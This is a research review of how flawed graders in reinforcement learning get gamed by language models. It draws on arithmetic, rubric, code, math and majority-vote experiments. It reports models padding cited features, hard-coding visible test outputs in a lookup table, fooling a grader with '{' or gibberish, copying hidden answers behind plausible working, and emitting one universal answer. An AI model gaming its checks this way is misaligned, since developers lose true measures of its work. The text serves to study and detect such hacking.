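Unlike an accept-or-reject grader, which can only be wrong about correctness, a grader that gives partial credit can also be wrong about how good a response is. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* studies this using rules that decide whether a software agent may carry out an action. Each decision depends on ten features, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations, and the model must explain the decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can find every minimal set of features that is enough to determine the decision. It can then score an explanation exactly, accounting for both irrelevant and missing features.

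A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.731 on held-out rules before reinforcement learning. In each run, the team trained it for 150 steps against either the exact grader or one of seven kinds of degraded grader, then scored the trained model exactly on 96 held-out cases. Where a table cell has two figures, they come from separate runs.

| Training grader | True score after 150 steps | Steps without any learning signal |
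|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.865 | 26 |
| Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Misreads each feature with 5% probability | 0.821 | 0 |
| Misreads each feature with 15% probability | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| Misreads each feature with 30% probability | 0.641 | 0 |
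| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.714 | 137 |
| Checks for missing features but not irrelevant ones | 0.692 | 75 |
| Checks whether the cited features are sufficient | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |

An explanation that cites all ten features always satisfies the grader in the last row, because together they always fix the decision. The model moved towards this during training, with the average number of cited features rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. At the end of the first run, this grader gave the held-out explanations 0.940, while the exact grader gave them 0.667, which was lower than before training. Both graders scored the same explanations of the same held-out cases, so the generalisation gap does not contribute to the 27-point difference. The grader that did not penalise irrelevant features also encouraged the model to cite extra ones,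 and gave a score of 0.974 when the true score was 0.692.

The grader that checked only the decision failed differently. Nearly all the model's explanations already stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps had no learning signal. The true score stayed close to where it began, at 0.714 with a standard error of 0.024. A plot would show the reward at 1.0 and the true score far below it, with a nearly constant gap between them. The easier a binary check is compared with the real task, the sooner a run loses its learning signal. The model can still change after that, though. When the team repeated the experiment with different software, one run that had lost its signal dropped 0.094 compared with the exact grader, as much as a run that had learned to pad.

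Like padding, random misreading left true scores below their starting point, which seems to contradict Plesner and colleagues. The apparent conflict is partly due to the amount of error here. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, about 80% of explanations contain at least one misread feature. The noisy grader's own scores were even lower than the true scores, so a developer watching the reward would have had a reason to investigate, whereas the padded runs looked excellent.

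By the end of training, the scores from the grader with outdated rules were more than 30 points below the true ones, yet the model improved about as much as with the exact grader. GRPO uses only comparisons within a group, and this grader still ranked most explanations in the right order. The team measured ranking mistakes before training by giving each grader pairs of explanations and counting how often it ranked the worse one higher. The rate was 4% or less for the outdated rules the team tested, 21% for the sufficiency check and 50%, no better than chance, for the check of the decision alone. At the same rate of ranking mistakes, graders that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored them too low.

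That multiple may vary between setups. In all ten runs with the second set of software, the sufficiency check led to worse results than the exact grader, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the loss was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and the team could not explain why it was smaller.

### Language models that grade against a checklist

The researchers added most of the grader flaws in these arithmetic and access-rule experiments themselves. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) studied graders that already had flaws. The models answered open-ended questions in medicine and science, which had no single answer to match. Each question came with a rubric, a checklist of criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A language model checked whether the answer met each criterion,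 and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same answers against the same rubrics, but its verdicts did not affect the reward. Before training, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the panel's majority on 17% of criteria in medicine and 24% in science, mostly because it was too lenient. GPT-OSS-120B disagreed on 8% in both fields.

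With the weak grader, the training reward rose steeply while the panel's score improved much less and levelled off. The team also looked at newly credited criteria, which the training grader accepted at one checkpoint but had not accepted 25 steps earlier. Over the weak-grader run, the share of these that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% in both fields and showed no upward trend. These figures are conservative because they exclude any criterion that even one panel member accepted.

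Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, were similar. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although its training reward was still rising. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at its last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

The weak grader made the same kinds of mistake throughout training. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, merely implied the required point, or mentioned something related but less specific. Each kind accounted for about a third of the cases, and the proportions barely changed. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. Answers that benefited from ordinary leniency became more common during training, so the model apparently didn't need to discover an unusual trick.

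Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs neither grader. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how probable the same model finds those answers without it. As training teaches the model what the rubrics ask for, the difference between the two probabilities should shrink. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. It cannot be guaranteed to work, for the reasons Moya and colleagues give. It depends on the model following a written rubric more faithfully than the weak grader applies it, which was evidently true here but might not be for other models or rubrics.

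The panel used the same rubrics as the training graders, and a grader gap measured with a shared rubric cannot reveal flaws that the rubric misses. Strong judges who compared answers without a rubric preferred the original model to the one trained with the strong grader. The trained model's answers covered more points but were less accurate and less concise.

### Is a cheap grader good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) reach a more optimistic conclusion on similar tasks in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They tested twelve language models as training graders on rubric-graded medical, legal and financial questions, and had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score the trained models. Gemma 4 26B, an open-weight model, was the best cheap choice. On average, models trained with it finished 1 point behind those trained with the best grader in each comparison and gained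 95% of the available improvement. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $0.45 with Gemma, compared with $133 with Claude Opus 4.6. The team picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a developer choosing in advance might do less well. Choosing the cheapest grader with at least 80% accuracy left an average shortfall of 2.7 points.

These findings conflict less with those of Mahmoud and colleagues than the titles suggest. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* compares models at the end of training and does not track how far each grader's reward moved away from the trusted score during training. A run can develop a wide gap between the two and still produce a useful model. Mahmoud's weak-grader run, for example, kept three-quarters of its HealthBench gain at step 450, and its peak was only 2.3 points below the strong-grader run's final score. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues consider a shortfall of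 about that size acceptable, although the comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and judges. A developer could therefore choose the weak grader because it is cheaper and still need the independently graded curve to know when to stop training.

The cheap graders also differed in their effects on training. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an F1 score of 0.76 (a measure of agreement with the trusted judges that combines precision and recall), and the 8-billion-parameter model trained with it was among the best. Qwen3 8B had about the same F1 as a grader, but training with it produced scores below those of the untrained model. LFM2 24B had a lower F1 of 0.54. An 8-billion-parameter model still improved when trained with it, but Qwen3 1.7B ended well below its starting point.

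The two graders may have had equal agreement but opposite results because one grader's mistakes were scattered and the other's were easy to reproduce, which would fit the arithmetic experiments. This explanation is a conjecture, because the team did not examine which errors caused which outcomes. The team measured agreement on a fixed set of responses, and a grader that does well on those may do much worse on the responses a model learns to write for it.

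## How is an independent grader built for code and for mathematics?

An independent grader has to catch the wrong responses that the training grader passes. For programs, developers usually build one by adding tests. Most mathematics problems used in training have a single final answer, so developers focus on how the grader compares the response's answer with the reference.

### From three tests to a hundred

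HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python exercises. One exercise asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, show a wrong solution by ChatGPT that boils down to this:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    shared = sorted(set(l1) & set(l2))
    return list(set(shared))
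```

The first line of the body already produces the correct sorted list. The second converts that list to a set and back, which can change the order because Python sets don't keep their elements sorted. The mistake is easy to miss because small sets of small numbers often come out in order. Python stores such a set in a table of eight slots, puts the number n in slot n mod 8, and reads the slots from first to last. In three of the original tests, the correct outputs are [], [2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], and the function returns all of them correctly. But when both input lists are [6, 8, 1], 8 goes into slot 0 and the function returns [8, 1, 6] instead of [1, 6, 8].

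A program counts as correct only if it passes every test, so failing one test in a suite of a hundred is enough to reject it. If a program gives the wrong output on a fraction f of inputs, it passes n randomly chosen tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. A program that is wrong on 5% of inputs passes three tests 86% of the time and 105 tests 0.5% of the time. But a program that is wrong on one input in a thousand still passes 105 random tests 90% of the time, so catching rare faults calls for inputs chosen to expose them.

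EvalPlus, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, prompts ChatGPT with the reference solution and some existing inputs to generate difficult new ones. It then makes many small changes to these, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list, and discards any input that breaks the exercise's stated conditions. Running the reference solution on the remaining inputs gives the expected outputs. EvalPlus raised the average number of tests per HumanEval exercise from 9.6 to 764.1. The measured success rates of 26 models fell, with the largest drop ranging from 19.3% to 28.9% depending on how many attempts each model had, and two open models overtook ChatGPT.

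The larger suite in Zhang's experiment, called MBPP+, also comes from EvalPlus, as *DolphCoder* (2024) notes.

Large suites are slow to run at every checkpoint, so Liu and colleagues also built a smaller one. They kept tests that together exercise the same branches of the code, catch the same deliberately planted bugs and reject the same wrong programs from other models. The smaller suite averages 16.1 tests per exercise, and they report that it is similarly effective. Every expected output comes from the reference solution, so an error in that solution causes grading errors, and the team found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong.

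### Tests that aim at particular faults

Competitive programming problems need better tests than short exercises, because a wrong program may fail only on a very large input or an unusual arrangement of data. Contests often keep their tests private, so training datasets use generated ones instead. *CodeHacker* (2026), which presents a system for generating tests that break faulty programs, evaluated the tests in such datasets. On problems with one right output per input, the tests in the CodeContests dataset rejected only 76% of wrong C++ programs, and those in the TACO dataset rejected 84%. The problem statements forbid the inputs used in 29% of the CodeContests tests.

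Replacing such tests can improve the reward signal. *HARDTESTGEN* reports that its generated tests, which cover 26,600 problems, raise precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, by 11.22 percentage points over existing tests. In the notation of Moya and colleagues, that is an 11-point fall in q, the share of accepted responses that are wrong.

A test written to expose a bug is useful only if its expected output is correct, and a new input has no expected output on record. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) addresses this problem in an audit of 20,375 programs that AtCoder, a programming contest site, had accepted. Coding agents, which are language models that can edit files and run commands, wrote new tests. The auditors counted a program as wrong only after a validator, written from the problem statement alone, confirmed that the input was legal and several independent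 accepted solutions agreed on the output. Slow but simple brute-force programs settled any disagreement. None of these checks relied on the site's own verdict, and the audit found real bugs in accepted programs.

Agreement between solutions is weaker evidence when the same model wrote them all, because they may share a mistake. *X-Coder* (2026) used majority votes to label its generated tests, and people then checked 150 tasks and found wrong voted outputs in 12.7% of them. Nearly all of those errors came from tests with an empty expected output, which a simple filter could remove.

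### Hidden tests that combine features

More inputs of the same kind cannot reveal a fault that appears only when parts of a program work together. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, wrote hidden tests for this purpose. Their benchmark has 30 tasks, from a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, to an operating-system kernel of 110,000 lines. A coding agent gets a written specification and a visible test suite, which averages 59 tests and checks one feature at a time. The hidden suite averages 93 tests and combines features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a hidden test might run one query that does all three. The gap is

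Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test the share of hidden tests. The reference solution for each task passes both suites.

SpecBench measures agents whose model weights stay fixed while the program they are writing changes from step to step. The comparison still applies because the agent and the search procedure that selects which version of the program to develop further both optimize the visible score, as training optimizes the reward.

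Nearly all agents scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but the gap tended to be larger on bigger tasks. Its 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution (28 in the paper's abstract). The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000 lines. The fit has an R² of only 0.21, so length accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Some of that fifth may be due to programming language instead, since seven of the nine smallest tasks use Python and every task of 25,000 lines or more uses C or Go.

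One of the widest gaps between visible and hidden test scores came from a task to build a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. This table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

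### What does a hidden-test failure mean?

Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking. The term suits the lookup table, but lack of skill would explain much of their evidence equally well. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, mainly because they did worse on the hidden tests while scoring about the same on the visible ones. We would expect the same from a less able programmer who isn't trying to game the tests, since combining features is harder than implementing each alone. The team read a sample of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, features worked separately but did not share information, which Zhao and colleagues say is not deliberate.

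They also added tests of combined features to the visible suite. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, apparently because the agent could already do the work but the original visible tests had not required it. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the combinations there were too hard for the agent.

Another C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, makes the label even harder to defend. Its developers had tested it on a standard collection of over 900 C programs, all of them valid, and had not used SpecBench. It still had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs. Of the 299 hidden tests for this task, 61 check that the compiler reports errors, so a compiler that handled every valid program correctly but never reported an error could have a gap of about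 20 points.

The case for Zhao's usage is that trusting the visible score misleads a developer whatever the cause of the gap, and that extra search often widened the worst gaps. In an earlier experiment on code for graphics processors, included as an appendix, the gap between success on the visible measure and success in realistic use grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. A model's skill doesn't change during such a search. But a program that doesn't yet work fails both suites and has a gap of zero, so some widening is expected as the visible score rises.

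By contrast, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Countdown-Code* that passing the visible tests and failing the hidden ones is not in itself evidence of reward hacking. They give one example of hard-coding and one of an ordinary bug. In an exercise on adding up squares, the visible inputs were [1, 2, 3] and [1, 4, 9], and the model wrote a program that returned 6 for the first list, 14 for the second and 0 for anything else. In an exercise on adding up the time covered by a series of intervals, the model wrote a sensible general method that mishandled overlapping intervals, which the visible tests did not include. To separate such cases, the team had a language model read each program along with both sets of tests and look for copied test values or hard-coded results. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 75% to 97% of the programs, depending on the benchmark and the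 model that wrote them.

Both programs passed the visible tests with a wrong solution, so both are accepted errors and the dispute doesn't affect the grader gap. The distinction does affect the choice of remedy. One more test with overlapping intervals would catch the second program, but a few more visible tests would do little about the first, since the model could copy those values too.

### Answer rules, model judges and proof checkers

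A mathematics grader first has to find the final answer in a response. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests graders by fuzzing, or feeding them many automatically generated responses to find mistakes. One flawed checker accepted a response if the reference number appeared anywhere before the final answer. It passed 83% of the wrong responses, while a strict version passed none. Because the generated responses were meant to provoke errors, the 83% measures the size of the flaw rather than how often a model would trigger it. Requiring the answer in one marked place and reading only that place fixes the flaw.

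The grader then has to check whether two answers are equal. A plain text comparison would reject 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Better checkers convert both answers into algebraic expressions and test whether the difference simplifies to zero. They also need rules for units, rounding, and solutions listed in a different order. Such checkers can also accept wrong answers. If a problem asks for the factors of x² − 1, the response "x² − 1" is algebraically equal to (x − 1)(x + 1) but does not answer the question. In practice, rejecting correct answers has been the larger problem, as it was for the rule-based checkers that Huang and colleagues tested.

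A stronger language model can recognise correct answers in unusual forms, which is why Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o for their trusted score. Such a judge makes mistakes of its own, so people should grade a sample of the same responses. Raw agreement can make a judge look better than it is. If a model solves 95% of its problems, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

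κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. The judge that accepts everything has a κ of zero. In one of the comparisons by Khalifa and colleagues, which concerned programs, the monitor and the annotators agreed 96% of the time but κ was only 0.60. That implies an expected agreement of about 90%, as happens when nearly every case has the same label.

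The human-graded sample can also be used to correct the judge's score. Suppose people find that the judge accepts 4% of wrong answers and rejects 6% of correct ones. A judged score of 0.67 then corresponds to a true score of (0.67 − 0.04) / (1 − 0.04 − 0.06) = 0.70. The two error rates may change as the model's writing changes, so the sample should include responses from late in training.

Proofs allow a much stronger check. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program verifies that each step follows from the rules of logic. Apart from bugs in that program, a proof that passes establishes the formal statement, provided the grader also rejects added axioms and the placeholder that Lean allows for unfinished steps. However, the formal statement may not mean the same as the original problem. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a careless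 translation can turn a hard problem into an easy or false one. Someone who understands both versions has to compare them, which limits how many problems a developer can grade this way.

### Renaming the objects in a logic puzzle

For some logic tasks, a stricter grader needs no extra tests or additional model. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that separates them. In a minimal example, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. A good answer is that a train is eastbound if it has a red car. A model can also answer "train0 is eastbound", which is not a rule, but a grader that checks only the labels accepts it because it labels both trains correctly.

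*Isomorphic perturbation testing* grades the same answer a second time after renaming the objects. Train0 becomes t1, train1 becomes t2, and the cars get new names, while colours and other properties stay the same. The rule about red cars still works, but the answer that names train0 fails because train0 no longer exists. An answer that passes with the original names and fails with the new ones is a shortcut, so the difference between the two scores is entirely a grader gap.

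On 1,000 such puzzles, GPT-5 nano gave 368 shortcut answers and GPT-5 gave 4. GPT-4o and the other models that Helff and colleagues class as trained without RLVR gave none, although that classification is presumed for OpenAI's models. A training experiment gives better evidence that the grader causes the shortcuts. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, changing only the grader. When the reward came from the original names, the reward and the score under the new names rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept climbing while the score under the new names levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points on a 10-point scale. When the reward came from the renamed puzzles, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

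Renaming does not catch every way of avoiding the task. A model could list each eastbound train's combination of colours and other properties and join the descriptions with "or". That answer would still pass after any renaming, and catching it would require testing it on new trains that follow the intended rule.

### What makes the second grader independent?

The grader gap can be written as

R − S = P(only the training grader accepts) − P(only the independent grader accepts)

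A response that both graders wrongly accept adds nothing to the gap between training reward and independently graded accuracy. If the training grader wrongly accepts 10% of rollouts and the second grader also accepts seven in ten of those, the measured gap is 3 points, even if neither grader ever rejects a correct response. The most important requirement is therefore that the two graders make different mistakes, and the other requirements are largely ways of achieving that.

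For code, the tests should differ in kind as well as number. The collection of 900 C programs contained only valid programs, so adding 900 more of them would not have tested error messages. For a model judge, using a different model family from the training grader makes shared blind spots less likely, but it does not help if both judges follow the same faulty instructions, as the rubric experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues showed. In mathematics, the same problem arises when both graders use the same reference answer.

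A second grader is no longer independent once its verdicts enter the reward. Choosing a checkpoint by the independent score creates a milder form of the same problem. The best of 50 checkpoints is probably ahead partly by luck, so measuring its accuracy properly requires problems that weren't used to select it.

Developers can test whether the two graders make the same errors by collecting or writing wrong responses that the training grader accepts, then counting how many the second grader catches. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, produced such responses for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models write code changes, or patches, to fix bugs reported in open-source Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote deliberately wrong patches, and Rajan ran each project's own tests on them. At least one wrong patch passed in 14 of 49 tasks. The same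 happened in 4 of 16 usable tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, after a single attempt at each. The SWE-bench part of the audit cost $6.04 in model fees.

Rajan also found that 134 published systems had pass rates 14 percentage points higher on the 14 weakly tested tasks than on other tasks of similar difficulty, and interprets the gap as wrong patches being marked correct. The confidence interval of 11.8 to 16.5 points suggests more certainty than the data support. All 134 systems attempted the same 49 tasks, and the 14 weakly tested ones come from only two projects, so anything else that makes those projects easier would produce the same result.

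### Stricter graders also reject correct work

To repair the weak test suites, Rajan used a language model to write new tests that would reject the wrong patches, and another model call to judge whether the tests would work. The judge approved the repairs for 10 of 11 tasks. Rajan then ran the new tests on the reference solutions, and 65 of 105 tests failed. One test expected a function to decode special characters in web pages, but the function is supposed to encode them. The judge had evaluated what each test was supposed to do, and failed to detect that many tests did not run or expected the opposite of the correct behavior. Only 3 of the 11 repairs passed this check, though letting the model try again raised the number to 9.

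A test that passes the reference solution can still be too strict for other correct solutions. Zhang examined all 2,821 rollouts in one group of runs that MBPP's original tests had rewarded and MBPP+ had rejected. Zhang first judged 69% of them to be wrong, then 60% and then 48% as the criteria were refined. The remaining programs had failed for other reasons, such as tests that rejected correct code, inputs that broke the exercise's conditions, unstated conventions and time limits. At 48%, a 10-point gap between the two graders would include fewer than 5 points of wrong programs that the original tests had accepted. A test that every trained model fails is not necessarily faulty, because several runs can learn the same wrong convention.

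*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports similar faults in tests that people had written and reviewed. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test imported a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description had not asked for. The 59.4% applies only to these 138 tasks, among which overly strict tests would be overrepresented. The results are compatible with those of Rajan's audit, which looked for the opposite error.

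Overly strict tests can favour a model that has memorised the original fix. One task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not specify. GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes. OpenAI treats this as a sign that the model had seen the material in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks to be broken, while a panel of engineers judged 249 to be broken. The engineers said the main problem was tests that let incomplete solutions pass in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. An audit that relies on agents may therefore miss some of the wrongly accepted solutions that a second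 grader is meant to catch.

Developers also tend to blame the model before the grader. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in the graders for a set of software reconstruction tasks, of which 24 rejected correct work and 2 accepted incorrect work. In all but one case, the team had first attributed the discrepancy to the model. Running the reference solution through the grader was not enough to validate the grader, because that only checks the cases the reference covers. The team worked out some expected results by hand and kept them with the grader as a permanent test, since results copied from the implementation would have repeated any mistake in it.

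## What has independent grading shown in mathematics runs?

In *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, another version of the paper *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested whether a more accurate grader would train a better model. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems with short reference answers, using 1,024 problems per step and eight rollouts for each. In the baseline run, only a rule-based checker decided the reward. In the other runs, a language model rechecked every answer the rules had rejected, to accept correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. The rules almost never pass a wrong answer, so the language model must have been responsible for nearly all the wrong answers accepted in these runs.

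One run used a small, unmodified reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, as the second grader. Another used the same model after fine-tuning. The team had it judge answers to 1,000 problems, kept the judgments that matched GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of them. On answers that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised the grader's average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall, the share of correct answers that it accepted, from 0.49 to 0.62.

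GPT-4o assigned the trusted score at each checkpoint. Two people had checked its grading of 200 responses and agreed with it closely (κ = 0.933). Those responses came from other models, so the check did not cover the strange output that appears late in a failing run.

In the run with the fine-tuned grader, the reward pulled ahead of the GPT-4o score after about 450 iterations, and training eventually collapsed. With the rules alone or the original small model, the two stayed close.

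The model fooled the fine-tuned grader in two main ways, by answering with a single symbol such as "{" or with a long string of gibberish. In one example, the problem was to add 1/10, 2/20 and 3/30, the reference answer was 0.3, and the model answered "{". The grader filled in the missing number from the reference, read the answer as the set {0.3}, and accepted it on the grounds that a set containing one number is equivalent to that number.

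### Better test results, worse training

The accuracy tests gave a developer no reason to reject the fine-tuned grader. On DeepScaleR answers, the rules combined with the fine-tuned model had a precision of 98.3% and a recall of 97.3%, compared with 98.6% and 96.8% for the rules combined with the original small model. A third model, trained by another team specifically to check answers, did far better than either model on the answers that the rules had rejected, with a precision of 90% and a recall of 86%. Yet the best benchmark average in the run that used it was 57.8, slightly below the 58.3 in the run that used the original model.

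After the collapse, Huang and colleagues tried to measure directly how easily the graders could be fooled, by pairing 471 problems with 13 kinds of bogus answer. Fine-tuning had made the small grader easier to fool with opening phrases that vouch for the answer (35.0% of attempts succeeded, up from 21.7%) and with empty symbols (29.5%, up from 23.6%), but harder to fool with gibberish (10.6%, down from 20.8%). Even so, gibberish was one of the two tricks in the run that collapsed, and the run with the original grader did not collapse.

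A test with prepared attacks did not separate the two graders cleanly either, probably because a model in training is not limited to prepared strings. One string that works reliably is enough, and whether the model finds one depends partly on what it happens to sample. Fine-tuning may also not be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned grader's prompt included the original question, while the untuned grader's prompt contained only the two answers to compare.

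Such tests can still rule out some bad graders. Two xVerify graders, which give a verdict without writing out their reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the bogus answers on the six kinds of attack that the team reported in most detail. The team did not report a training run with either grader.

### A results table that hides the collapse

The team evaluated every run on six mathematics benchmarks, first with a rule-based checker and then with GPT-4o. These are the averages.

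| Training grader | Best score, rule-based evaluation | Best score, GPT-4o evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Rules only | 55.1 | 58.4 |
| Rules and untuned model | 58.3 | 60.4 |
| Rules and fine-tuned model (collapsed) | 58.1 | 59.9 |
| Rules and third-party answer checker | 57.8 | 60.0 |

The table gives each run's best result. The collapsed run is only 0.2 points behind the best healthy run because its best result came before the collapse. Someone who saw only these numbers would conclude that the fine-tuned grader was about as good as the others.

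Even the near tie between the collapsed and healthy runs is partly due to luck. On AMC23, the collapsed run scored 77.5% and the healthy run 70.0%, a difference of three problems out of 40. On the other five benchmarks, the collapsed run averaged 1.7 points lower.

A paper can reasonably report a run's best checkpoint if that is the one a developer would keep, and the collapsed run did produce a useful model before it collapsed. But readers also need the later scores to judge whether a grader will stay reliable during longer training.

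The comparison between healthy runs also changes in the last column. Adding the untuned model to the training grader improved the result by 3.2 points under rule-based evaluation, but by 2.0 under GPT-4o. On Minerva Math, the order reversed. The rules scored the model trained with rules alone at 37.5% and the one trained with the untuned model added at 41.2%, while GPT-4o gave them 53.3% and 50.0%. The rule-based evaluation had rejected many correct answers from both models, but more from the one trained with rules alone.

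### When the prompt gives the answer away

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on about 24,000 problems from the BigMath dataset, with the correct answer hidden in each prompt as a problem number. Regrading the final answers cannot show whether the model copied the hidden answer, so they asked each test question twice, once with the correct answer as the problem number and once with an incorrect one. They counted a response as a true solution only if the model was right both times.

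| Model | Correct with the right hint | Correct with either hint |
|---|---|---|
| After 10 steps | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| End of training | 67.9% | 5.7% |
| Trained without hints | – | 48.4% |

The gap between the two measures grew from 11.5 points after 10 steps to 62 points at the end. Most of the change came early, since 92% of responses relied on the hint by step 20. In a programming version, the share reached 81% only around step 300.

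The plotted test accuracy in this run stagnated or fluctuated, but the score that required both answers to be right fell by about four-fifths between step 10 and the end. Whether the model stopped improving or got worse therefore depends on the measure. The stricter score may exaggerate how much ability the model lost, because a model that always copies the hint will answer wrongly when the hint is wrong, even on problems it could solve without help.

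Reading the reasoning was a less reliable check than changing the hint. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5.3 to label the two groups of responses that their gradient-based detector produced, based on 16 examples from each. At step 20, GPT-5.3 classified 31% of the examples from the more suspicious group as honest work, but only 4.5% of that group passed the test with changed hints. The model being trained often wrote plausible working that led to the answer it had copied.

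The team also tried to repair the model, starting from its state at step 10. They sampled new responses, kept the correct ones that their gradient-based method classified as honest, and fine-tuned the model on those. True accuracy rose from 30.5% to 37.1%, still 11 points below the model trained without the hints. Choosing among the correct responses at random raised it only to 32.0%.

### Rewarding the most common answer

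Some developers train models without reference answers. They sample many responses to a problem, treat the most common answer as correct, and reward the responses that agree with it. Because the model being trained supplies the answers used for grading, it can raise its reward just by giving the same answer more often.

For a single problem, let m be the probability of the model's most common answer. With enough samples, the vote picks that answer and the average reward is m. If the answer is right, accuracy is also m and there is no grader gap. If it is wrong, accuracy is at most 1 − m, so the gap is at least 2m − 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on this reward drives m towards 1, so if the most common answer is wrong at the start, the gap also grows towards 1.

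The proposition treats each problem separately, and under that assumption accuracy is more likely to plateau than to collapse. Suppose the most common answer is wrong on 40% of the training problems. If training pushed every m to 1 and changed nothing else, the reward would reach 1.0 and accuracy would settle at 60%, which could well be higher than the starting accuracy.

Training on majority answers can make held-out accuracy collapse. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 16 problems per step and 32 rollouts for each. They compared it with training on the true answers, using average accuracy on three held-out sets of competition problems. When the training problems came from the MATH dataset or past AIME competitions, the two methods reached about the same peak accuracy. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398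 problems, the majority-answer run kept pace at first, peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, and then deteriorated badly, while the run with true answers kept improving. Majority-answer training on MATH collapsed similarly when it continued for more than two passes through the data.

As accuracy fell, the reward jumped towards its maximum. The model's distance from its starting point also rose sharply, despite a small penalty on that distance. The team read the outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This strategy earns the maximum reward under the majority rule, since identical answers always agree. Accuracy fell rather than levelling off because the model had learned one answer for all problems instead of becoming more certain of a separate answer to each.

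The same reward did not cause a collapse when the team trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The model settled on one answer per problem, and accuracy stayed high. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that the model agreed with itself on all 30 problems before it found the universal answer. Full agreement left no learning signal, so training stopped changing the model. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model still disagrees with itself, so training keeps pushing the model toward a shortcut.

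### Why majority answers work at first

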